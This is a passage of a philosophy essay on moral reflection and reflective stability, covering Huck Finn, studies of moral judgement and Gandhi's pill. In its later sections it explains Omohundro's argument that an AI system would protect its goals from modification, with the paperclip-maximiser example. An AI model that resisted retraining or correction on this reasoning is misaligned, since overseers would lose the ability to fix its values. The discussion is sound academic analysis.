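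Huck makes the opposite mistake. On Arpaly's reading, he has spent weeks talking to Jim and noticing, without thinking about it, that Jim is a person much like himself, who shares his language, stock of knowledge and superstitions. Before the episode with the slave hunters, Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim. So when he can't bring himself to betray Jim, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is the reason not to betray him. Arpaly would not praise Huck if he were responding to something like the big eyes that make us favour baby animals. She developed the argument in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and she uses the term "inverse akrasia" for cases like this, in which someone does the right thing against their own best judgement.

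Arpaly's view fits people most of us have met. She describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* around and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his friends. We tend to think he is a good person who is bad at abstract thought. But Arpaly also mentions people with liberal opinions who cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Their unreflective reactions conflict with their judgement just as Huck's do, but in their case the judgement is right. Arpaly can say that Huck is responding to a good reason and they are not. This distinguishes the cases for an observer who already knows which reasons are good, but not for Huck, who has to decide what to do without that knowledge.

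Her account has also met objections. James Montmarquet argued that Huck deserves no praise because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim, a claim that *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects. Zoë Johnson King argued that if Huck has no idea he is doing the right thing, he does it by accident. Holton replies that people can respond skilfully to something without knowing what they are responding to. For example, cyclists have to lean to turn without skidding, and they normally start to lean by briefly turning the handlebars the wrong way. Most don't know they do this, yet they do it reliably and not by accident. But Holton doubts that Huck is like the cyclists, because Huck notices that he is protecting Jim and worries about it.

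Clarke (2020) objects in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that neither Bennett's reading nor Arpaly's fits the end of the novel. After Jim is captured and locked in a cabin, Huck could easily free him but goes along with Tom Sawyer, who wants the escape to be like one in an adventure story. For three weeks they keep Jim in the cabin and fill it with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck remarks on how well it worked. It is hard to believe that a kind boy would do this to a friend he regarded as his equal.

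Clarke thinks Huck had realised only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. That would explain his lie to the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's hypothesis does, and on her own account it wouldn't earn him praise. Since we can't observe unconscious perceptions directly, Clarke thinks we should be slower to credit people with good ones. Arpaly could reply that Huck lost sight of Jim's humanity for a while, and Holton sets the final chapters aside because he thinks Twain stopped characterising Huck carefully in them. Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly, and Clarke's general point doesn't either. If an observer can't easily tell whether a feeling is a response to a good reason, the person who has it may find it just as hard.

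Clarke's criticism of Bennett is more damaging. Bennett hopes that sympathy can check principles, but Huck's principles have already affected his sympathies. When Jim talks about rescuing his children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them but not for the children. If the family had been white, he would probably have felt for all of them.

Holton instead concludes that Huck isn't acting against his best judgement, because at the crucial moment he has none. For public readings of the episode in 1895, Twain introduced it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience" and added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Huck is uncertain, and part of him already recognises that there is something moral to be said for protecting Jim. He also realises that he would have felt just as guilty if he had given Jim up.

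Twain wrote these additions about ten years after the novel, in which Huck says that he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton's reading is therefore open to doubt as an account of the published book, but it probably describes a more common experience than Bennett's does. Harriet is more likely to have two half-formed moral views, one of which she has been taught to defend, than a clear judgement opposed by a mere feeling.

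### What would make reflection better

A natural reply is that Huck reflected badly and would have endorsed his sympathy if he had reflected better. Clarke defends a similar view. After meeting the slave hunters, Huck decides that trying to do right is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes "handiest at the time". Clarke blames Huck's later cruelty on this decision to give up deliberating.

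Huck had plenty to think about. He knew that some states had abolished slavery and that abolitionists helped slaves escape. He had heard his father rant about a black man from Ohio who was allowed to vote. He had been brought up to think that black people don't mind being separated from their families as much as white people do, but then he heard Jim grieving for his wife and children. He could have found out whether other slaves were like Jim, or taken a short boat trip to Illinois and asked an abolitionist why slavery was wrong. Clarke blames Huck for never asking whether slavery is wrong, though not for failing to realise that it is.

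But to say that Huck should have reflected better, we need to know what makes reflection better. If "better" only means that the reflection reaches the right answer, the reply is true by definition and doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know the answer. We would need a standard that someone could apply without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

Rawls's requirement that people be calm, well informed and disinterested is one possible test of when to trust reflection, but calmness gives the wrong result in Huck Finn's case. Huck is happy and light-hearted when he has resolved to turn Jim in, and agitated when he protects him. Disinterestedness doesn't rule out turning Jim in either, because Huck doesn't stand to gain from it and would lose a friend.

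Being well informed helps much more. Whether Jim grieves for his children as a white father would is a matter of fact, and Huck can find out without having any view about slavery. The morality he learned relies on many false beliefs about such facts, so correcting them would weaken it considerably.

Even so, someone can take in new facts without changing his principles much. Near the end of the novel, Jim gives up a good chance of freedom to stay with Tom, who has been shot. Huck concludes that Jim must be "white inside". As Clarke says, this allows Huck to approve of freeing Jim while still believing that black people in general are inferior. He has adjusted his beliefs to fit the evidence and made them more coherent. We can still criticise him on neutral grounds, because he invented an exception for one man and never checked whether it applied to everyone else too. But a more careful racist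 could check, explain away each case, and end up with a complicated set of beliefs with no obvious factual mistake.

Edwards is harder still to criticise in this way. The worst thing in his outlook is that he could contemplate people in eternal agony without pity. Even if we say that he was wrong about God or hell, his lack of pity wasn't a mistake about the facts.

Bennett would add that good reflection exposes principles to feelings. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whom the First World War turned from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. Owen wrote that anyone who had watched a man die of gas would stop telling children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett admits he can't document the change in detail, but he thinks what Owen saw made it impossible for him to hold the principle.

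However, Bennett doesn't think feelings should always override principles. A mother with a frightened, sick child may have to hand him to the doctor while he screams. Bennett also thinks it was right to fight the Nazis, and that a soldier in that war should not have let its horrors make him a pacifist. So, on his view, Owen was right to let his feelings change his principles, but a soldier thirty years later would have been wrong to do so. Bennett can explain the difference by saying that the second war was worth fighting and that patriotic self-sacrifice isn't always good. But these are moral judgements of the sort that reflection was supposed to test.

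He seems to accept that this can't be avoided. Nobody can coherently call her own morality bad, just as she can't coherently say, "I believe this, but it is false." She can only suspect that some of her principles are mistaken and keep them open to changes that she would later be glad of. This is reasonable advice, but being glad of a change doesn't show that it was an improvement, since an SS officer who got rid of his last scruples might be glad too.

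So we can partly define better reflection without assuming which conclusions are right. Someone reflects better if she has more of the facts, looks for evidence against her view, tests her exceptions on new cases, and finds out at first hand what her principles lead to. These criteria are enough to fault Huck, but probably not everyone who reaches monstrous conclusions. To fault the rest, we have to rely on our own moral judgements.

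### How stable quick judgements are

These arguments rely on one fictional boy and a few historical figures. Experiments can show how ordinary people judge, though many record only a quick answer. Their results matter for reflection mainly because reflection has to start from some judgement. If Giovanni says one Monday that it is acceptable for him to fly to the wedding and the next Monday that it isn't, he can't find a principle that fits both answers.

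Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested the stability of moral judgments by asking people to rate the same six dilemmas twice, a week apart. They recruited 461 people online and analysed the answers of the 288 who came back for the second week and passed attention checks both times. Nearly all were British. In each dilemma, a character could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated whether the character should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), where 4 meant neither. The researchers changed the characters' names in the second week so that participants would be less likely to remember their earlier answers.

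For the average dilemma, about half the participants gave a different rating the second time, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The share who crossed the midpoint ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Slightly more than half the participants reversed their judgement on at least one of the six dilemmas. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues (2017).

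To test whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants back for a third week, and 241 gave usable answers. The odds that someone would reverse a judgement between the second and third weeks were about five times as high if they had already reversed it between the first and second, whereas one would expect most changes to last if reasons had produced them. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma because they had thought about it or discussed it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Questionnaire scores for open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking did little to predict who would change.

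The evidence about reasons is weaker than the evidence of instability. Someone thinking hard about a difficult case may change her mind more than once, and one of the questionnaires was not very reliable. The researchers acknowledge that some of the instability may come from measurement error, because people can have steady opinions that a seven-point scale doesn't capture. But those who crossed the midpoint moved by more than three and a half points on average, which is a lot to attribute to slightly different uses of the scale.

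Nobody asked these participants to reflect before answering, so the study doesn't show that reflection is unreliable, but it does suggest an easy precaution. Before Harriet relies on a judgement about a hard case, she can set the case aside for a week and judge it again. If her answer changes though she has learned nothing new, she shouldn't put much weight on either answer.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions, used a conjuring trick to reverse some of their answers, and then asked them to explain those answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and many gave clear, coherent arguments for the view they had just rejected.

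Some participants may have trusted what was on the page, and perhaps none would still hold the new opinion after a week's thought. But the experiment does show that defending a view fluently is poor evidence that a person held it beforehand, or that the reasons they give are the reasons they had. If Harriet can explain very well why it isn't her place to correct a colleague's slides, she shouldn't take this as a sign that she has a principle about it.

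### What happens when people do reflect

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked whether expertise and reflection protect people from irrelevant influences. They gave professional philosophers and other academics trolley cases, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. Participants also chose between a public health programme with a guaranteed result and one with an uncertain result. Some participants saw the programmes' results described as lives saved and others saw them described as deaths, although the numbers were the same.

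The philosophers' answers depended on the order of the trolley cases and the wording of the health problem at least as much as the other academics' did. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a settled opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case, but this made no difference.

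This result does concern reflection, because the participants had a chance to reflect and a prompt to do it well. But they paused only briefly in the middle of a questionnaire, and a philosopher writing a book about trolley cases reflects much more than that. The finding about experts is harder to dismiss, since some of them had presumably spent years on these problems. They may understand the arguments far better than other people do and still be influenced by whichever case they read first.

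There is also some evidence that thinking about reasons can make a choice worse. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues let college students choose a poster to take home. They first asked some of the students to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice.

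One explanation is that people find it easier to say what is good about a funny poster than about a Monet, so those who had to give reasons chose the poster they could give reasons for. Something similar may have happened to Huck, who had words for property, theft and what he owed Miss Watson, but none for what was wrong with betraying Jim. But choosing a poster is a small matter of taste. How pleased people are a few weeks later is a reasonable test of that choice but a bad test of a moral decision like Huck's, since he would have been miserable whichever way he chose. The experiment also tested only one kind of reflection, listing reasons just before choosing, so it gives Harriet no reason to stop thinking, though it does give her some reason not to ignore a consideration merely because she can't put it into words.

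Other experiments ask what people do when they discover that they have broken a general rule. A standard example, due to the economist Maurice Allais, involves a lottery with a hundred tickets. You will draw one ticket, and you choose first between A and B, then between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
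| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them certain to be rich, and D, because they will probably get nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger prize. These choices break the independence axiom, the rule that we should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option we choose. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. So anyone who follows the rule and chooses A must also choose C.

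Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave students problems like this one along with written arguments for and against the rule. Most of the students who had broken the rule didn't change their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to obey, with money at stake, and then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had said she wanted to follow, they showed her the conflict and let her reconsider. In this study, though, many people revised their choices to fit the rule.

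The two results are compatible, because the experiments asked people to do different things. Slovic and Tversky's students read arguments both for and against the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already chosen the rule, so some may have changed their other choices partly to be consistent with it. Someone who sees that a rule she accepts in the abstract forbids a choice she likes may decide that the rule is wrong or, if she starts from the rule, that the choice was a mistake. Giovanni faced this kind of conflict between Singer's principle and his judgement about the wedding. Both experiments show people reflecting, but we can't tell from either whether those who kept the rule reflected better than those who gave it up.

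People also sometimes change their moral judgements in response to reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which some people changed their minds after reading a strong argument against their view, and an experiment by Horne and colleagues (2015) in which some did so after realising that a judgement conflicted with a principle they accepted. Reflection therefore does more than produce excuses for what people already think, but it doesn't reliably remove the effects of how they came to consider the question.

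### Which desire observers call the true self

The remaining experiments concern the judgements that philosophers use as evidence about identification. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is convincing because most of us agree that the craving isn't really his own. Frankfurt and Watson both explain this by saying that he in some way rejects the craving. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) thinks this explanation is wrong.

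Knobe compares three versions of a story about a woman, Sandra. In one, she craves heroin and wishes she didn't. In another, she feels an aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects a desire in both versions, but people tend to say each time that her true self is against heroin. Knobe infers that they are responding to whether the desire is good, not to whether she rejects it. In the third version, Sandra keeps feeling drawn to one subject at university, but whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that she should study another. Neither subject is better, and people tend to see her true self in the desire she rejects.

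Knobe's post is a summary and gives no figures for these cases. But he, George Newman and Paul Bloom had earlier published experiments in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). They found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good, so observers with different moral values disagreed about which behaviour expressed that self. The effect didn't depend on whether the behaviour came from the person's beliefs or her feelings.

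These are quick reactions to short stories about other people, so they give little evidence of what Harriet would conclude if she thought hard about herself. They also don't refute Frankfurt or Watson, who could reply that they are explaining what makes a desire someone's own, not how the public uses the phrase "true self". But both rely on our reactions to addicts, and those reactions are weaker evidence if we would have had them anyway because we think heroin is bad. Likewise, when Harriet says her malice isn't the real her, she may only be expressing disapproval of it.

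The same doubt applies to readers' judgments of Huck. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that readers see him as a good boy with his heart in the right place, and that a theory of moral praise should explain why. If Knobe is right, readers may see Huck's real self in his sympathy for Jim because they approve of it. A slaveholder reading the same chapter might have thought Huck's conscience was the best part of him.

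## Reflective stability and instability

A slaveholder who preferred Huck's conscience to Huck's sympathy might have examined all his own values and found nothing he wanted to change. If so, his values were reflectively stable. Harriet's are not, because she would get rid of her malice if she could. This clearly doesn't make his values better than hers. We need a more exact definition of reflective stability to see what it does imply.

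### What counts as stable

Let $v$ stand for everything an agent wants and values, including how much weight she gives to each thing. Let $E(v)$ be the values that an agent with values $v$ would choose to have after reflection. Her values are stable when

$$E(v) = v$$

and unstable when $E(v)$ is anything else.

Harriet chooses by the standards she already has. If a head injury made her callous, that wouldn't show that her kindness had been unstable, because she wouldn't have chosen to lose it. Keeping the same values for decades doesn't show that they are stable either. A man who has never asked why he despises his neighbours might stop despising them after an hour's thought.

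Stability also depends on the amount of reflection. Someone might keep her values after an afternoon's thought but change them after ten years of reading. Values that result from one round of reflection may also change in the next. If Harriet got rid of her malice, she might notice that she had been working late mainly to beat her colleague, and then rethink her career. Her new values, $E(v)$, would then be unstable, and we would have to consider $E(E(v))$.

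### Three kinds of instability

Harriet already disowns her malice, so she knows without further reflection that she would remove it if she knew how. Her judgements about what is worth wanting may be stable, and her values count as unstable only because $v$ includes desires she doesn't value. Many people are in this position. In the online discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter, Roko, says that people are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate. He thinks evolution gave us this trait and that most people in the discussion would rather be without it.

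In other cases, a person is content with a value but would change it if she understood where it came from or what it implied. Suppose Harriet values loyalty to her team, and then realises that her idea of loyalty would require her to cover for a teammate who has falsified safety tests. She might decide that loyalty matters less than she thought. She couldn't have listed loyalty among her disowned desires beforehand, because she had no objection to it. Roko explains such discoveries by arguing that evolution did not require our values to be consistent, so we find the conflicts only when we reflect or new situations bring them out. Learning about other ways of life can have the same effect, as it did for Williams's knight.

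The philosopher Krister Bykvist describes a different problem, in which a man would prefer being unmarried if he married, and would prefer being married if he stayed single. He may know this in advance, and neither preference need rest on a mistake. Harriet would be satisfied with her present values without the malice, but this man would wish he had chosen differently whichever option he took.

He could still ask why his preferences follow this pattern. If he always wants whatever he lacks and wishes he didn't, he has a disowned desire much like Harriet's, and he might try to deal with it before deciding about marriage. But if each preference would be a sensible response to a different way of life, he has nothing to correct.

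A woman with the opposite disposition, who would prefer whichever option she took, would have an easier life. But she couldn't use her future contentment to decide whether to marry, because she would be content either way.

### Gandhi's pill

Some values are much more stable than these examples suggest. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) imagine offering Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want people to be killed, so he would probably refuse it. Yudkowsky and colleagues think most sets of goals would be stable in the same way, as long as the agent can correctly predict what a change to itself would do.

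*Preference stability* spells out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Gandhi expects that if he takes the pill, he will want to murder people.
2. He expects that he will then murder some.
3. By his present values, those murders would be bad.
4. So, by his present values, he should refuse the pill.

Gandhi can reach this conclusion just by caring about the people who would die, without any special attachment to his own values. He knows that after taking the pill he would be glad he took it, but this doesn't count in its favour, because he is deciding by the values he has now.

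The argument comes from the literature on artificial intelligence, where the usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone suggests that it should care about preserving ecosystems instead. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) points out that the machine needs some criterion for comparing the two goals. Its only criterion is the number of paperclips, and by that criterion it does better to keep its current goal.

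Omohundro (2009) gives the general form of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*. He assumes that a sufficiently powerful system will come to have a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Such a system will want to protect that function, because it can best maximise its utility by continuing to pursue it rather than something else. For example, a system that loved books would do terribly by its original standards if someone altered it to love burning them.

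The core of this reasoning is simple mathematics. Suppose an agent has utility function $U$ and is considering whether to replace it with $U'$. If she keeps $U$, she will later choose the available option that scores highest on $U$, which we can call $x_U$. If she switches, she will choose the one that scores highest on $U'$, or $x_{U'}$. Since nothing available scores higher on $U$ than $x_U$ does,

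$$U(x_U) \ge U(x_{U'})$$

So by her present standards, switching can't lead her to choose anything better, and it may well lead her to choose something worse.

This assumes that she would have the same options either way, that nobody else would react to the change, and that she cares about her values only because of what they lead her to do. Omohundro lists three exceptions, each of which breaks one of these assumptions. An agent might have to delete part of its utility function to save storage space, leaving it more resources to act with. It might have the peculiar goal of storing a utility function other than its own. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge and let others know, so that they are afraid to harm it.

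The exception about revenge, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is the most relevant to people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a friendlier version, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts and can therefore make deals more easily. A businesswoman who cared only about profit might make more money if she came to care about keeping her word, provided her customers could tell. Her greed would then be unstable, even though she had never disowned it or found anything wrong with it.

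A LessWrong contributor called erratio asks what Gandhi should do if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. He should probably take the pill if his aim is that as few people as possible die and he couldn't bring himself to kill without it, but he should refuse if his aim is never to kill anyone himself. So whether an aim is stable can depend on exactly what the aim is.

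In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the general argument by denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent who gives up a goal does not thereby violate this requirement, because it no longer has the goal.

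This seems right about some goals. If I want tea tomorrow only on condition that I still feel like it then, I have no reason to protect my taste for tea. But Gandhi wants people to stay alive whether or not he goes on wanting it. If he swallowed the pill, he would do so while he still had that aim, knowing that deaths would follow. This looks like an ordinary failure to pursue a current aim.

In an online discussion of the timing problem, one of the three philosophers accepts that someone who believes killing is wrong may have a reason not to become a killer. He says only that a thesis about all intelligent agents can't rely on such beliefs. But Gandhi's reasoning doesn't seem to rely on them. The paperclip machine has no moral beliefs, and if its goal is that paperclips exist regardless of what it later wants, it has the same reason to refuse a change to that goal.

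### Why people are exceptions

In the example, Gandhi's decision is easy because he has one aim, knows what it is, and knows what the pill will do. Real people often lack all three. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the assumption that an intelligent agent has a single overriding goal. Evolution selected organisms for fitness, but it did so by giving them a huge variety of separate dispositions, which they have to trade off against one another.

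Once an agent has more than one ultimate value, Gandhi's reasoning no longer gives a single answer. If Harriet judges by loyalty, she has a reason to stay loyal and also to care less about fairness, because fairness sometimes makes her act against her friends. If she judges by fairness, she has a reason to care less about loyalty. Few people have a settled view of how much each of their values matters. If Harriet had one, she could combine loyalty and fairness into a single aim and use it to evaluate any proposed change, so the conflict wouldn't be a problem.

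Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, distinguishes several ways human values are unsettled. They are contradictory when a person has firm opinions that conflict, for example about family loyalty and the claims of people in general. They are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and answers differently depending on how the question is worded. New technologies often create such cases, because the old values don't clearly apply to them. Values also change under social pressure or when people take on new roles, and Armstrong suspects that people don't notice most of these changes. Other people can also manipulate a person's values.

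If someone's values are underdefined, it isn't clear what it would mean for her to keep them. Suppose Harriet has never considered whether she owes anything to a colleague she dislikes. When she thinks about it and decides that she does, she has filled a gap in her values rather than kept or rejected an old one. She might have filled it differently if she had first thought about a different colleague.

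But some apparent changes of value are only changes in instrumental desires. One reader replied to Armstrong with the example of someone who cares more about food than about his weight until he gets fat and has health problems. Perhaps he wanted an enjoyable life all along.

People also have aims about their aims. Harriet wants to be a kinder person, and many people hope to become wiser without knowing what a wiser person would value. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that we regard many past changes in moral values as progress and expect more. An AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They conclude that fixed moral values are undesirable, though most random changes would be worse.

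This gives people a reason to let some of their values change, which Gandhi doesn't have in the example. But his reasoning still applies to the wish to improve. Someone who wants to have good values would refuse a pill that made her stop caring whether her values were good. She might happily read a book that could change her mind, because she trusts argument more than pills. So people can be open to changing many of their values and still have a strong reason to protect how they judge those changes.

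### An illustration with numbers

When values are unsettled, the result of reflection can depend on very small differences. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent cares about loyalty and fairness. She gives loyalty a weight of $w$ and fairness a weight of $1 - w$, so that at 0.5 she cares about them equally. Each time she reflects, she revises the weight by the rule

$$E(w) = 0.5 + k\,(w - 0.5)$$

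where any result above 1 counts as 1 and any result below 0 counts as 0. The number $k$ fixes how reflection affects her. If $k$ is 1.5, each round makes the distance from 0.5 half as large again. If $k$ is 0.5, each round halves it.

| Rounds of reflection | $k = 1.5$, start 0.52 | $k = 1.5$, start 0.48 | $k = 0.5$, start 0.52 | $k = 0.5$, start 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.5200 | 0.4800 |
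| 1 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.5100 | 0.4900 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.5050 | 0.4950 |
| 4 | 0.601 | 0.399 | 0.5013 | 0.4988 |
| 6 | 0.728 | 0.272 | 0.5003 | 0.4997 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5001 | 0.4999 |

With $k$ at 1.5, an agent who starts at 0.52 cares only about loyalty after eight rounds, and one who starts at 0.48 cares only about fairness. With $k$ at 0.5, both approach an even balance. So $k$ determines whether the agents move to an extreme, and if they do, a small difference in where they start can determine which one they reach.

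The first rule might describe someone who reconsiders every dispute from the side she already favours and finds the other side a little less convincing each time. The second might describe someone who worries that she has been giving too much weight to whichever value she favours. Real people don't follow either rule exactly, and their circumstances change while they reflect.

The example also shows that stability, as defined above, can be fragile. Under either rule, someone at exactly 0.5 stays there, so her values are stable. But if a quarrel with a friend moves her to 0.49, further reflection will take her to 0 under the first rule and back towards 0.5 under the second. People who call a set of values stable often assume that it would survive a small disturbance, but $E(v) = v$ doesn't guarantee this.

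Someone can approve of each step without approving of the result. At 0.52, the agent is happy to move to 0.53, but she might be appalled by the thought of not caring about fairness at all. If she could see the whole series in advance, she might refuse the first step for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill.

### From stable to correct

Stable values aren't necessarily correct, though people sometimes defend their values by saying that they have thought hard about them and would keep them. Suppose Gandhi accidentally takes the pill, which makes him want people to die, and someone then offers him an antidote. He foresees that if he takes the antidote he won't kill anyone, which would be a loss by his new values. So he refuses it by the same reasoning that had led him to refuse the pill. Both sets of values are stable, but they can't both be right about whether to kill.

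He may also be grateful for the pill and think it freed him from a childish squeamishness. This is self-ratification, in which someone approves of a process by the values it gave them. Brainwashing can work the same way. A cult might keep a recruit awake for days, repeat its doctrines to her and cut her off from her family. If it succeeds, she may say she needed all this to see clearly. Her approval is very weak evidence, because she would say so whether the doctrines were true or false.

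Brainwashed values can be stable even when the recruit knows how she got them. Some recruits would give up their values if they learned this, particularly if their loyalty depended on a false belief, such as that the leader can heal the sick. But a thorough cult could tell its recruits everything about its methods and also teach them to admire those methods. Those recruits would keep their values, just as murderous Gandhi keeps his despite knowing all about the pill.

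Another reply is that reflection is good only if the person would have approved of it by the values they started with. This requirement would exclude both cases, since the recruit would never have agreed to the treatment and Gandhi refused the pill, but it would also exclude some improvements. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, describes Derek, who falls into a neo-Nazi ideology as a teenager and gives it up as he matures. The younger Derek would find his later decency contemptible, and under this requirement that contempt would count against his becoming decent.

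Lenman thinks that the older Derek can dismiss the younger one's opinion as unreasonable. He accepts that Derek would be relying on his present values, but like Watson he thinks there is no other way to criticise a value. This is a fair account of what Derek should think, but it doesn't make the stability of his values evidence that they are right, because a committed Nazi could dismiss the liberal opinions of his youth in the same way. Philosophers have also imagined ideally coherent eccentrics, whose values would be stable and bizarre without any brainwashing.

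People who start in different places may come to agree only because they follow the same rule. In the illustration, agents who halve their distance from 0.5 will approach 0.5 wherever they start. If the rule had used 0.9 instead, they would all have approached 0.9. We would need some reason other than their agreement to think that the rule led to good values.

A philosopher could avoid these problems by defining correct values as those one would keep on reflection, which makes the inference from stable to correct true by definition. But she would have to say that Gandhi was correct before he took the pill and that the murderer he became is also correct, each by his own standards. Some philosophers accept such conclusions, but they cannot then use stability to show that Gandhi was right and the murderer wrong.

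### From unstable to mistaken

A value can be sound even if someone would reject it on reflection, because the standard she uses to reject it may be flawed. On Bennett's reading, Huck would get rid of his sympathy for Jim if he could, so his sympathy is unstable even though it is a good motive. Similarly, a woman who has always despised weakness might want to be rid of her grief for her brother. Her grief is also unstable, but the fault is in her contempt for weakness.

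Under the first rule in the illustration, nearly every mixture of loyalty and fairness is unstable, while caring only about loyalty is stable. People can still reasonably care about both, and they should worry instead about a way of reflecting that turns every slight preference into an obsession. In Bykvist's case, neither of the man's preferences need be mistaken, though acting on either one would make him reverse it.

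A desire's instability suggests a mistake when we have independent reason to trust whatever causes the change. For example, Harriet might stop wanting her colleague to fail because she has learned that there are two posts, not one. The change alone doesn't suggest a mistake, because a lie about the posts might also have changed her mind.

### What stability does show

If a person's values are stable, the reflection in question would give her no reason, by her own standards, to change them. To change her mind, someone else would have to bring up something she hasn't considered or appeal to a standard she doesn't accept. We can also predict that she will resist attempts to alter her, as both Gandhis do. All of this would be equally true of a fanatic.

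Stability is also useful to the person who has it. Lenman quotes G. K. Chesterton's example of a man who wants a blue world. He will make slow progress if he paints one blade of grass each day, but none if he changes his favourite colour each day. Lenman says that a man who keeps changing his favourite colour is bad at living, though not necessarily bad at logic. Most of us want to complete projects, keep friends and look back on our lives without too much shame, and we can't do these things if we repudiate our values every few months.

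Lenman contrasts us with imaginary creatures he calls Super-Anchorites, which at each moment care only about that moment. Such a creature wouldn't care what it did yesterday or what will happen to it in an hour, so it would have no use for stable values. Lenman therefore treats stability as something that creatures like us have reason to want, and he describes reflection on one's values as an attempt to achieve a certain condition more than an attempt to find something out.

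This makes the value of stability depend on what else a person cares about, and other considerations can outweigh it. Lenman imagines Derek beginning to doubt his neo-Nazi views and wondering whether to keep them for the sake of a consistent life. That would be stupid, as Lenman says. Someone who finds that his values are wrong should change them, even though changing them constantly would make it hard to achieve much.

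Harriet could become stable either by losing her malice or by ceasing to mind it. If stability were all she wanted, she could choose whichever was easier. But she wants to lose the malice because it might harm her colleague, and because she doesn't want to be someone who enjoys his suffering. It is harder to say whether she would still want this if she knew much more and had far longer to think.

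## What an agent would want after ideal reflection

Many philosophers think that what a person would want if she knew more and thought longer determines what is good for her, or what she has reason to do. They propose an idealization procedure, a specified way of improving an agent, such as giving her full information. They then treat the improved agent's desires as authoritative.

People can want things that do them no good, and they can lack desires for things that would benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although they are badly matched and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple only because she has never tasted it. Theories that appeal to ideal reflection explain these mistakes by what the person would want if she knew better, while keeping the idea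 that her good depends on her own desires.

According to theories of this kind, the desires an agent would have after ideal reflection make things good for her. These theories would be false if an informed Harriet's wish to lose her malice were only a reliable sign of some independent fact about malice.

### Four versions of the proposal

Richard Brandt's account of ideal reflection improves only the agent's grasp of the facts. In 1979 he proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with relevant information. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it can't survive this. Suppose Harriet's malice began at school, when a teacher kept comparing her with a cleverer girl. If she reminds herself whenever she feels it that this colleague has never harmed her, the malice may fade. But if it doesn't, Brandt has to call it rational,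 and her wish to be rid of it might disappear instead.

In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Railton improves the agent much more and then uses him as an adviser. He imagines a person, A, becoming A+ by gaining unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full information about himself and his circumstances, and faultless skill at choosing means to his ends. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

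Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear liquids. Railton adds that people can discover such interests without imagining an adviser. For example, Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better the next day, and after several trips comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill.

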